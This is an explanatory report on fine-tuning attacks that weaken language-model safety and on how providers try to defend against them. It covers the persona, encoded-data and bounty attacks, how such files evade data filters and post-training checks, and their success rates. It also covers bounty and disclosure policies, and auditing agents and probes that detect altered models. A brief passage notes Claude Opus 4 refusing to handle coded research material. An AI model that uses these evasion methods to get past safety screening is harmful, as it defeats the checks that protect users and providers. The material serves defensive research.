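Kazdan and colleagues also propose a defence that works while the model is in use. The original model writes the first fifteen tokens (words or pieces of words) of every answer, usually about one sentence, and the fine-tuned model continues from there. The provider doesn't have to inspect the training data or change the training process.

The idea follows from the earlier finding that safety training mostly affects the first few words. For a harmful request, let R mean that the model opens with a refusal, and H that it gives a harmful answer. Then

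P(H) = P(H | R) · P(R) + P(H | not R) · P(not R)

A model with good safety training is safe because it usually refuses harmful requests (P(R) is high) and rarely gives a harmful answer after refusing (P(H | R) is low). The training offers little protection in the second half of the formula, where the model doesn't begin by refusing. When the team forced the original Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to begin without a refusal, it gave harmful answers 87% of the time.

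The persona attack works by lowering P(R). In Llama it cut the share of harmful requests that the model refused at the outset from 91% to 17%, while P(H | R) stayed at about 5%. The new attack left P(R) at 86% and raised P(H | R) from 4% to 65%. (The measured values don't fit the formula exactly, probably because the team measured some of them by forcing the opening words.) Having the original model write the opening restores P(R), so it should stop the persona attack but not the new one. The results for Llama support this. The last column shows, for comparison, the effect of Llama Guard, a separate classifier that withheld answers it flagged as harmful.

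| Training data for Llama 3 8B | No defence | Original model writes the opening | Filter on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient persona | 73% | 14% | 11% |
| Answers that open by agreeing to help | 56% | 10% | 19% |
| Ordinary data | 47% | 14% | 25% |
| The new attack | 56% | 48% | 47% |
| Openly harmful examples | 96% | 72% | 82% |

Across Llama and two other open models, the defence cut the success of the persona and agreement attacks by 71% on average. It worked less well on Mistral 7B, where the two attacks still succeeded 21% and 27% of the time. Kazdan and colleagues caution that the defence depends on the original model's safety, because a model that often complies with harmful requests will write compliant openings.

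The result for ordinary data is perhaps the most useful to a provider, because benign fine-tuning had been the hardest case to patch. With this defence, a provider could let the customer's job finish and still recover most of the lost safety. Llama's rate fell from 47% to 14%, fairly close to the 8.7% it had before fine-tuning.

The defence barely helped against the new attack. In an idealised version of the test, the researchers themselves began the answer to every harmful request with a refusal, as if a perfect detector had spotted them all. The new attack then succeeded more often, 65% of the time on Llama and 74% on Mistral, probably because the model had learned to treat a refusal as its cue to continue. On Gemma, the third model, the rate fell slightly. Training on openly harmful data also still worked despite the defence, so a provider would still need to moderate training data. The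 team did not test the defence against encoded data, because the original model could not read the encoded requests.

The method would also cause problems for honest customers. A business that fine-tunes a model to sort emails into categories may want answers only a word or two long, so the original model would write the entire answer. A customer who needs a fixed format or a house style would get replies that all open with a sentence from the original model. The provider could exempt some customers, or use the original model's opening only when it is a refusal, but the second option would need a reliable way to recognise refusals. Kazdan and colleagues do not present the method as a complete solution, and they suggest combining it with others.

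### The rules that should have excluded the bounty

The award is surprising because OpenAI had ruled out paying for this kind of flaw. Its bug bounty, launched in April 2023, offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws (OpenAI, 2023). It excluded model safety issues on the grounds that they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. OpenAI asked people to report those issues on a separate form.

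The 2023 rules made an exception for problems with a directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. OpenAI may have thought that a way past the safeguards on its fine-tuning service qualified, or it may have relaxed the rules by 2025. It does not appear to have explained the award. The 2023 rules also barred researchers from publishing the flaws they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted", because the public should know about serious problems a company chooses not to fix. Kazdan and colleagues got both a reward and permission to publish, a better outcome than those rules suggested.

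Companies were already paying for some jailbreaks by then, but mostly through small programmes with narrow targets. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. The researchers were to test a safety system Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 and narrowed the subject to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biology and chemistry.

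A flaw in a fine-tuning service doesn't fit these contests well. OpenAI's contest required a prompt that worked in a new chat with GPT-5, so an attack that first retrains the model would not have qualified. The contests also helped companies most with defences they were already building. A researcher who found a weakness elsewhere in the product needed an exception to qualify.

In March 2026, OpenAI broadened its bug bounty programme with a public Safety Bug Bounty for misuse that does not count as a conventional security flaw, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remained out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This is close to the reasoning of 2023, except that a fixable safety flaw can now earn a reward. The policy makes sense for a company that wants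 reports its engineers can act on, but it gives researchers little incentive to report the flaws that are hardest to fix. A fine-tuning attack might or might not qualify, depending on whether OpenAI sees the fix as blocking one pattern in the data or as making fine-tuning safe.

The programs with the largest rewards for jailbreaks have stayed private. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. This secrecy is reasonable for methods that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it means the public may never learn which flaws participants found or whether OpenAI fixed them. By November, OpenAI was offering up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings in its general bug bounty (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

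In May 2026, Anthropic replaced its separate disclosure policy with a public bounty. The old policy, which Anthropic (2026) reproduced when closing that programme, excluded adversarial testing of its models but welcomed reports of jailbreaks by email. The bounty also excludes jailbreaks and directs reports of them to an email address. Neither set of rules guarantees payment for a report like the one from Kazdan and colleagues. The old policy also did not cover systems run by other companies, such as the Amazon service on which the team had altered Claude 3 Haiku.

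On 5 December 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported a researcher's allegation that Anthropic had ignored emails about a jailbreak that still worked (*Anthropic*, 2026). This is one person's account, so it is weak evidence about how Anthropic handles reports in general.

### When a researcher may publish

Project Zero sets its own deadline and publishes when it expires. In its bounty rules, Anthropic instead asks researchers to disclose nothing to outsiders until it gives written permission, though it says it supports their right to publish. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix or for that permission.

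OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep a security flaw confidential while it works on a fix, and offers to coordinate publication afterwards. This guidance, from November 2025, does not cover jailbreaks or what a researcher should do if no fix is under way. Under the guidance, OpenAI generally doesn't assign flaws on its own servers a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue that security teams use to track software flaws. So even if OpenAI treated a fine-tuning attack as a security flaw, there would probably be no public entry for customers to check or for later researchers to use in retesting the attack.

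OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish when it reports flaws in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually waits for the vendor's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it if the vendor does not respond or has not acted diligently enough. A researcher who reported a fine-tuning flaw to OpenAI could reasonably want the same right. Kazdan and colleagues had a good experience without it because both companies agreed to publication.

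### Proposals for a better system

Researchers who test fine-tuning services have to upload data designed to weaken a model's safety and then ask the model for harmful material, which a provider would normally punish. Kazdan and colleagues note that OpenAI can restrict the account of a customer who repeatedly triggers suspicion. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules.

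Anthropic's current bounty rules include part of this protection. The company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, although it alone decides what counts as good faith. Because the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, it is unclear how far the promise covers someone who reports one by email. The promise would also be of little use to a researcher who lost the account needed for a retest.

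In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues went further and called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and shared infrastructure to pass a report to everyone it may affect. The last proposal addresses a problem seen in Kazdan and colleagues' case, where the same attack worked on models from two developers through services run by OpenAI and Amazon, and nobody knew how many others were vulnerable. Under its old policy, Anthropic asked researchers to send a separate report to each affected company, and it now promises never to stop them from doing so. Researchers still have to work out who is affected and find the right contact at each company. The shared reporting tool FLARE-AI is an early attempt to do that work for them.

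Each additional recipient of a notice could leak the method before anyone has a fix. That risk was probably small for the fine-tuning attacks of 2025. The researchers were going to publish anyway, and a provider notified in January could have started screening for the pattern before attackers read about it.

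## What providers say they check before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI does not seem to have announced any screening for the pattern in Kazdan and colleagues' attack, but it has described its general checks on fine-tuning and has added to them since 2023. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of the same models through its Azure cloud service, has published a similar account of its own checks.

### OpenAI's checks since 2023

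When OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning in August 2023, it promised to screen training data but didn't mention testing the finished model. The following April, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) listed six new features, none of which was a safety check. By then, thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. Qi and colleagues had shown six months earlier that fine-tuning on ordinary data could weaken a model's refusals.

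OpenAI seems to have first mentioned post-training evaluation in its GPT-4o post of August 2024, where it wrote that it ran the tests "continuously". It wrote the same about fine-tuning on images in *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024). "Continuously" may mean that OpenAI retests models after release, which would help it find models altered by attacks it hadn't known about earlier. But its customer guide describes only an assessment at the end of the fine-tuning job.

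The guide describes that assessment in much more detail, and its section on safety checks was online by September 2025, when Egler and colleagues consulted it. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm instructions, propaganda and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. OpenAI doesn't state the pass thresholds for the categories. None of the 13 obviously covers code with hidden security flaws, one of the harms FAR AI trained models to produce in 2024.

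OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the checks for a newer method, in which the customer supplies a program that scores the model's answers rather than a file of correct answers. OpenAI screens both the training data and the test data when the job starts. If the customer pauses the job, OpenAI also screens the partly trained model before the customer can use it. The customer can reuse a file that has passed screening "without delay". If that means OpenAI doesn't screen it again, a file accepted before a change to the filter could still be usable after the change.

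The last measure is restricting suspicious accounts, which Kazdan and colleagues found in OpenAI's policies as of January 2025. This may be the only measure left against an attacker whose training file and fine-tuned model have both passed the checks, but outsiders can't see how often OpenAI uses it.

None of these posts and guides credits an outside report. OpenAI could have been responding to outside research when it announced its post-training evaluation, since Qi and colleagues had discussed that remedy ten months earlier and OpenAI already knew of the encoded-data attack. But OpenAI was also about to open a much stronger model to every paying developer, which would have been reason enough to add a check.

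### Microsoft's checks on Azure

Microsoft announced both data moderation and post-training evaluation on 21 May 2024, three months before OpenAI's GPT-4o post. Microsoft employee AliciaFrame (2024) gave two reasons in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*: customers worried that fine-tuning would accidentally remove a model's safeguards, and Microsoft wanted to stop people from removing them on purpose. Qi and colleagues had reported both problems in 2023, but the post doesn't mention any research.

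The same post announced a public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning on Azure. A month later, Halawi and colleagues' paper gave an assurance that nobody could launch the encoded-data attack because OpenAI let only trusted partners fine-tune GPT-4. The Azure preview weakens that assurance, since OpenAI's restriction applied to its own service and Azure customers had another way to fine-tune the model. It is unclear whether the attack would have passed Microsoft's two checks, but neither looks well suited to catching encoded text.

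According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Azure first screens the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the model and measures how often the answers are harmful. Microsoft says it tests its standard models the same way.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories tested in the finished model | 13 | 4 (violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, self-harm) |
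| Pass thresholds | Set by OpenAI, figures not given | Set by Microsoft, figures not given |
| What a customer learns about a rejected file | That it contains too many violations or seeks forbidden outputs | The types of harm, and in at least one case a count and sample line numbers |
| What a customer learns about a rejected model | The categories it failed | The categories it failed |

Azure's four categories don't obviously include fraud or malware, so a model trained to write phishing emails might pass. Microsoft may catch such a model with other filters once it is in use.

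After evaluating a fine-tuned model, Microsoft keeps only the final verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", and doesn't store training data as part of the evaluation. This protects customers' privacy. But if a researcher reported a new attack, Microsoft would have no stored scores for identifying earlier models that had narrowly passed, so it would have to test the earlier models again.

The line numbers come from a complaint Ayala (2025) posted on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*. Azure had rejected a file over violent content, with a count of 70. Ayala's organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed it to change the content filters on its finished models, but that permission did not cover the check on training data.

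Tests by Murphy and colleagues indicate that by 2025 Amazon screened training data and Google did not. Amazon's filter was strict enough to reject ordinary passages from books. If either company also tested models after fine-tuning, those tests did not stop FAR AI from using the altered models. Anthropic's part in checking Claude models fine-tuned through Amazon is unclear.

### How strict OpenAI's data filter is

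Accounts differ on how many flagged examples it takes for OpenAI to reject a fine-tuning file. Halawi and colleagues understood in 2024 that one was enough. *Using Harmless Data to create Harmful AI*, which describes a system that stops training when it detects harmful data, could be read the same way. Kazdan and colleagues write that OpenAI rejects files with too many violations but doesn't say how many. For their own study, they assumed a limit of 15%.

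OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 10.2% of Kazdan and colleagues' attack data, yet OpenAI trained GPT-4o on about a thousand of those examples. At that rate, the training file would have contained about a hundred flagged examples, so OpenAI would have rejected it if the public tool were the training filter and one flag were enough. Egler and colleagues later submitted the same attack and the ordinary dataset it was based on, and OpenAI's service accepted both.

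Customers on OpenAI's developer forum report stricter screening than the limit of somewhere above 10% that this might suggest. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, from August 2025, a customer ran every example through the public tool, which flagged hardly any, but OpenAI still refused the file. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, another customer removed every example that triggered even one category, leaving 6% of the original data, and OpenAI rejected that too.

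Let a be the share of a file that the public tool flags, and suppose that OpenAI rejects a file when

a > τ

for some secret limit τ. Since OpenAI accepted a file with a = 10.2%, τ must be at least 10.2%. Since it rejected files with a = 0, τ would also have to be below zero. No limit fits both, so the filter must be measuring something other than a. A single tightening of the rules wouldn't explain it either, because customers were reporting these rejections in about September 2024, before Kazdan and colleagues' job, as well as in 2025.

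The training filter and the public tool are probably different classifiers. OpenAI indicated this in 2023 when it described a second system built on GPT-4. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer reported successfully training on some examples that the public tool had flagged, so the training filter isn't simply a stricter version of that tool.

OpenAI would have had good reason not to rely on its public moderation tool alone. It introduced the tool to detect sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm, which leaves out most fraud and malware. That may be partly why the tool flagged only about a fifth of Qi and colleagues' openly harmful examples in 2023. By 2025 it still detected only 60% of the harmful requests that Kazdan and colleagues used for testing.

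The two classifiers may also screen for different content. Several customers whose files were rejected were working with political material, such as campaign emails and tweets labelled with the author's stance. "Propaganda" is one of the 13 categories in OpenAI's tests of finished models, and if the data filter uses a similar list, it could reject a campaign email that contains nothing hateful or violent.

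OpenAI's rejection message gives two possible reasons, that the file contains "too many examples" that break the rules or that it "attempts to create model outputs" that do. The second reason doesn't depend on a count, so OpenAI may be judging what the file as a whole is meant to teach. If so, a customer could remove every flagged example and still fail. Such a filter would go further than judging examples one at a time, but it evidently wasn't reliable, since files designed to teach harmful behaviour kept passing.

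The rule also seems to vary by model. A customer wrote in *Fine-tuning blocked* (October 2025) that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This fits FAR AI's finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo had few safeguards of its own.

Halawi and colleagues may still have been right about the GPT-4 preview in early 2024. They worked closely with OpenAI, which may have told them the rule. Their test couldn't confirm it, because OpenAI's classifier flagged nearly all their plain-English examples, which would have exceeded almost any limit. OpenAI might also reject a file over a single example in the most serious categories, such as sexual material involving children, but tolerate some flags in milder ones. This guess would reconcile most of the accounts.

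There are a fair number of these forum posts, and the posters agree that the public tool is a poor guide to what the training filter will reject. OpenAI's support staff nevertheless advised a customer whose data was rejected to check it with that tool. The posters do have a grievance, though, and some of their files may have broken the rules in ways they didn't mention.

### Different verdicts on the same job

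Some of the inconsistency may be due to chance. A customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* ran two jobs at the same time on the same data, changing only a label attached to the instructions. One finished and OpenAI blocked the other. If part of the filter is a language model, its output can vary between runs, so a file near the limit could pass in one run and be blocked in another.

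The same problem affects tests of finished models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on whether safety scores for 150 fine-tuned versions of two models stay the same when someone repeats the test or makes a trivial change to the training. Fine-tuning made the results less consistent.

Even a perfectly fair test has some random error. If a model gives harmful answers at a true rate p, and the provider tests it with n prompts, the measured rate has a standard error of

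√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true rate is 5%, the standard error of its score on 100 prompts is about 2.2 percentage points, so it could easily score 3% or 7%. Having many categories makes an unlucky failure more likely. If an honest customer's model has a 1% chance of failing each of 13 independent categories by bad luck, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. OpenAI hasn't said how many prompts it uses, so these figures are only illustrative. An attacker whose model narrowly fails can also train another and hope for a better score.

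OpenAI has also changed its checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an old job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed a safety evaluation that the earlier one had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had "rolled out an update" to prevent this from happening again. The reply was public, but it was meant for the customer whose model was rejected, and it didn't explain what had gone wrong. The test named in a later complaint, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* (2026), sounds like the third version of a check on refusals. If it is, OpenAI has revised that check at least twice, but the name doesn't show when or why.

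### The case for keeping thresholds secret

Publishing the thresholds would help attackers. Someone who knew how many flagged examples OpenAI tolerated could include slightly fewer in a file and expect it to pass the first time. Secrecy didn't stop Murphy and colleagues, who found out by experiment how much harmful material would get through. But an attacker who has to experiment leaves a record of rejected files, and OpenAI can restrict the account.

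A record of rejected files is of limited use for identifying attackers, because honest customers produce one too. OpenAI's message doesn't identify the offending examples, so customers on the forum describe splitting their files and submitting each piece to see which fails. To OpenAI, this must look much like an attacker probing the filter. Azure gives line numbers, which spare honest customers much of this work but also show an attacker what to rewrite. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its checks, so an attacker's failed attempts are free.

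The argument for secrecy is stronger for detectors that use a language model, since an attacker who knows the detector's instructions can write data to mislead it. Egler and colleagues expect attackers to try this against their auditing agent, for instance by planting training examples that describe the dataset as harmless. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, and they published its instructions anyway so that others could build on the work. A company protecting a live service might reasonably be more cautious about publishing its detector's instructions.

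None of this justifies withholding the date of a fix. OpenAI could announce that it changed its data filter on a given day in response to a given report, without disclosing the threshold or the method. Attackers would learn little that they couldn't already learn from having a file rejected, while researchers would learn a good deal more. For example, a dated notice from late 2023 would probably have settled the conflicting accounts of Zhan and colleagues' dataset.

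## Running the disclosed attacks again in 2025, and trying to detect them

Since OpenAI doesn't announce its fixes, outsiders who want to know whether a reported attack still works have to run it again. Egler and colleagues did this in 2025 with eight published attacks, because they needed altered models to test a detector on. They trained all eight models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and every job got past the service's checks.

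Three of the jobs repeated attacks that researchers had already reported to OpenAI. Two used the two versions of the encoded-data attack, and the third used the attack that had earned Kazdan and colleagues a bug bounty. All three ran on the GPT-4.1 version dated 14 April 2025. By that date, OpenAI had known about the encoded-data attack for about a year and the bounty attack for almost three months. It later offered this newer model for fine-tuning, and both attacks worked on it too.

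Egler and colleagues generated new encoded files with software from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* rather than reusing the original ones. OpenAI may therefore have blocked the dataset that Halawi and colleagues reported in 2024, but it had not blocked the method.

The attacks may have become weaker. In the audit reports that Egler and colleagues reproduce, the two GPT-4.1 models trained on encoded data gave harmful answers to 48.7% and 34.7% of encoded requests. Halawi and colleagues had measured 99.4% and 95.1% on GPT-4. The bounty attack reached 31.3%, down from 57% on GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 may be more resistant, or OpenAI may have added a partial defence. But the encoded tests used different requests from the 2024 ones, and a language model ran them and had to encode the requests itself, so some attacks may have failed because of its mistakes.

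The oldest attack in the set, the obedient persona from 2023, ran on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released a month after Qi and colleagues published. The fine-tuned model complied with 84% of harmful requests. Murphy and colleagues had found that the 2023 attacks no longer worked on current services, and the persona attack had also failed on GPT-4o when Kazdan and colleagues rebuilt it. Egler and colleagues got it to work on GPT-4.1 by hiding the persona examples in a larger file of ordinary ones. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged some of the ordinary examples, including a harmless passage about the fear of death, but none of the persona examples.

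### Whether the researchers had special access

The retest's results may not apply to ordinary customers, because OpenAI could have relaxed its checks for an account linked to safety research. Some of the model names in the audit reports include the account's name, "mats-safety-research-1". MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers that helped fund the study.

Egler and colleagues describe no arrangement with OpenAI like the one Halawi and colleagues reported, in which OpenAI's red-teaming programme gave them early access. They didn't need special access to the model, since OpenAI lists the same version of GPT-4.1 in its guide for ordinary customers. OpenAI also kept the altered models available throughout a study of more than 1,400 audits, many of which involved sending them harmful requests. OpenAI either didn't detect this activity or chose not to interfere with an account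 whose name explained it.

### A second retest in April 2026

OpenAI's fine-tuning service has since accepted some of the same attacks from a group at Yonsei University in South Korea. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) submitted four published attacks, all built from harmless data. The persona attack and the bounty attack ran on GPT-4o and on all three sizes of GPT-4.1.

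A third attack, first published in 2025, ran on GPT-4o, but OpenAI consistently blocked it on the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged nothing in the data, so Yoon and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had learned to recognise the attack's pattern. This is probably the best evidence so far that OpenAI blocks a method as well as harmful content, but it comes from only one attack, and Yoon and colleagues don't report trying variants. If OpenAI did add a rule for that pattern, it apparently didn't apply it to GPT-4o.

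The older attacks may not have kept their full strength, even though the jobs were accepted. Yoon and colleagues rebuilt them all from one very small set of examples, and the rebuilt attacks damaged safety less than the team's own new attack. They also cut the smallest model's score on school mathematics problems from 82.5% to about 2%.

The new attack uses preference tuning, in which a customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one. The data looks like an honest attempt to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. Tuning on it raised the attack success rate to 59.1% on GPT-4o and 70.2% on GPT-4.1, for less than two dollars per model. An honest customer could do the same damage by accident. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but its compliance with harmful requests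 rose from 11.3% to 87.3%.

New forms of encoded-data attack have also continued to work. *Invisible Safety Threat* (2026) describes one that its researchers ran on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service.

### An auditor that questions the altered model

To detect attacks whose individual training examples look harmless, Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that examines the whole fine-tuning job. The agent, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4), can read the training file, question the model before and after fine-tuning, write and run short programs, and test either version on a standard benchmark of harmful requests. It can also have a cheaper model read the entire file in sections and report anything suspicious. After about twenty steps, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider decides what score is too high.

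The agent needs access to the training data because many altered models give harmful responses only when prompted in a particular way. The audit reports include harmful response rates for several of these models.

| Altered model | Ordinary requests | Requests in the manner of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient persona (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 10% | 84% |
| Bounty attack (GPT-4.1) | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| Encoded data, code that resembles English (GPT-4.1) | 14.3% | 34.7% |

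A provider that sent only ordinary requests to the second model would have found almost nothing wrong. The third model should have looked more suspicious, since the unmodified GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to only 5.3% of ordinary requests in another audit. If OpenAI ran its usual post-training evaluation on the third model, the evaluation did not block it.

On a fine-tuning service, the attacker has to use the uploaded file to teach the model when to misbehave. The provider therefore usually has the information needed to trigger the attack, if it can recognise it. In one audit, the agent read three encoded examples, worked out the code and sent both models a harmful request written in it. The original model couldn't understand the request, but the fine-tuned one answered it. GPT-4 had failed to work out the same code in 2024. The code that resembles English was harder for the agent because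 it had to keep track of words across a long passage.

This approach requires no access to the weights. A company that only resells fine-tuning of another developer's model could use it, provided the company could see the customer's file and query both models.

### How many attacks the agent caught

Egler and colleagues audited each of the eight attacks and five legitimate models twenty times with each set of tools. The columns show the share of harmful jobs caught when the threshold allowed a false alarm rate of 0%, 1% or 5%.

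| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questioning the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools except running programs | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

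The best detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 56.2%, nearly three times the rate from the standard benchmark alone. Letting the agent read the training data as well as question the models raised detection from 1.4% to 20.3%, which supports reading the data first, since without it the agent was guessing at what to ask.

The 56.2% figure is less reliable than it looks. When Egler and colleagues removed the agent's ability to run programs, detection at the 1% level fell to 4.2% but barely changed at the 5% level. Running programs is unlikely to matter that much at one threshold and so little at the other. A more likely explanation is that the agent gave a few audits of honest models very high scores. Because a single audit of an honest model accounts for the whole 1%, one or two wrong verdicts can raise the threshold above the scores of most attacks.

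The AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The full set of tools scored 0.811, the same as the set without programs. The agent with the data, questioning and the adapted benchmark did best, at 0.865, even though it caught fewer attacks at the 1% level. A provider might reasonably prefer this simpler set of tools, which caught 45.3% of harmful jobs with no false alarms.

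The results are also averages over attacks that vary widely in difficulty. With all tools, the agent caught every attack at least once, but it did worst on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up bad behaviour from number sequences written by a misbehaving model. A real attacker would choose the attack that the agent misses most often, and could also submit the same job repeatedly. If each audit independently had a 56.2% chance of catching a job, at least one of three submissions would get through about 82% of the time. The provider could prevent this by remembering earlier verdicts on the same file.

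Some false alarms involved honest customers whose models had nonetheless become less safe. The agent found that a model trained on Alpaca, the ordinary dataset that had damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, would fulfil a lightly disguised harmful request that the original GPT-4.1 refused. Egler and colleagues still counted a high score for such a model as an error because they were trying to detect malicious jobs, but a provider might prefer to block it. Other alarms were plain mistakes from the customer's point of view. For example, the agent gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it classified the data as containing false medical information.

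Published attacks may also be easier to catch than new ones. Egler and colleagues suspect that the agent scored a hidden-trigger attack so highly partly because Claude's training data described such attacks. Prior publication may also have affected Yoon and colleagues' tests in 2026, which asked five newer language models to look for malicious intent in training data. All five flagged the persona data every time and the bounty attack's data at least 98% of the time. Four of the five never flagged the team's own new attack, and the fifth flagged it 8% of the time. The older attacks had been in print for a year or more, but their data also looks odder, which could make them easier to detect. Yoon and colleagues do not report how often the five models flagged ordinary datasets, so the near-perfect detection rates for the older attacks can't be compared with the agent's 56.2%.

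### One correct flag in nineteen

Malicious jobs are presumably rare, and this makes even a small false positive rate expensive. Let π be the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The probability that a flagged job is malicious is then

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. With all its tools, the agent would flag about 56 of the malicious jobs, along with 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, or 999. About one in nineteen of its roughly 1,055 flags would be correct.

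Nobody outside the companies knows the true share of malicious jobs. If it were one in a hundred, more than a third of the flags would be correct. The false positive rate is just as uncertain, because it was estimated from audits of five legitimate models. One false alarm in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.4%, and repeated audits of the same five models provide less evidence than independent ones. At 5.4%, the provider would wrongly flag about 5,400 honest jobs, and only one flag in 97 would be correct.

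A detector like this is therefore a poor basis for automatic rejection, but it could be useful for choosing which jobs a person should review. A thousand reviews for every 100,000 jobs seems manageable for a large company, though the 999 honest customers would have to wait while staff read their private data. The 44 missed jobs would go ahead unless a later check caught them.

Egler and colleagues put the cost of an audit at about $1, less than 1% of the $120 they paid for an average fine-tuning job. That price is for a simple audit, in which the agent only reads the data and questions the models, and which caught 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Using the full set of tools costs more, but they don't say how much. They also ran ten simple audits and had another agent review them and investigate further. This caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a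 single simple audit, but it presumably costs more than $10 a job. That is affordable on a $120 job but far too much for one like Yoon and colleagues', which cost $1.70. A provider could charge a minimum fee, which honest customers with small datasets would notice most.

A better language model should improve the agent. In the simple set-up, OpenAI's o3 came fairly close to Claude Sonnet 4, with 16.6% against 20.3%. The open model Qwen 2.5 72B gave honest jobs suitably low scores but couldn't expose the altered models. However, Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet over the stronger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle coded text or material on weapons of mass destruction.

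### Reading the model's internal activity

The auditing agent has to work out an attacker's code, and a sufficiently obscure code might defeat it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* instead measures the model's internal activity as it reads an encoded request. The model has to understand the request to answer it, so this activity may show that the request is harmful even when the text looks like nonsense.

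The detector is a linear probe, about the simplest classifier there is. If h is the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces at the last token of a request, the probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are values learned from labelled examples and σ squeezes the result into a range from 0 to 1. The provider treats the request as harmful if p is above some threshold. This takes very little computing, and the provider doesn't have to trust anything the altered model writes.

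The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on honest tasks and on encoded harmful data, then trained one probe on the activity of several copies. They tested the probe on new requests, including some in codes absent from its training data. Its accuracy was 99.3% on the code that hides a message in ordinary-looking English and 99.5% on a code from a new family. Its lowest accuracy was 96.8%, on a new variant of a code it was trained on. OpenAI's public moderation tool caught almost none of the encoded requests.

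When the researchers trained the probe only on plain text, it often missed encoded harmful content, but adding examples from a single family of codes improved it greatly. This suggests that the model represents harmful meaning similarly across codes, but not similarly enough to plain text for a probe trained only on plain text to detect it reliably.

The researchers also looked for other signals of harm. They trained a probe, removed the direction it had used from the data, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first hundred or so probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that any single probe could miss harm that shows up in a different direction, though the result might also mean that an attacker would have to disguise many signals at once. A provider could use several probes, but nobody knows how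 many would be enough.

The researchers did not test the probe against an attacker trying to evade it. Customers of a commercial service can't see the model's internal activity, which makes evasion harder, but their fine-tuning data changes the weights that produce that activity. The study also left out the attack from Davies and colleagues, in which innocent answers secretly stand for harmful ones.

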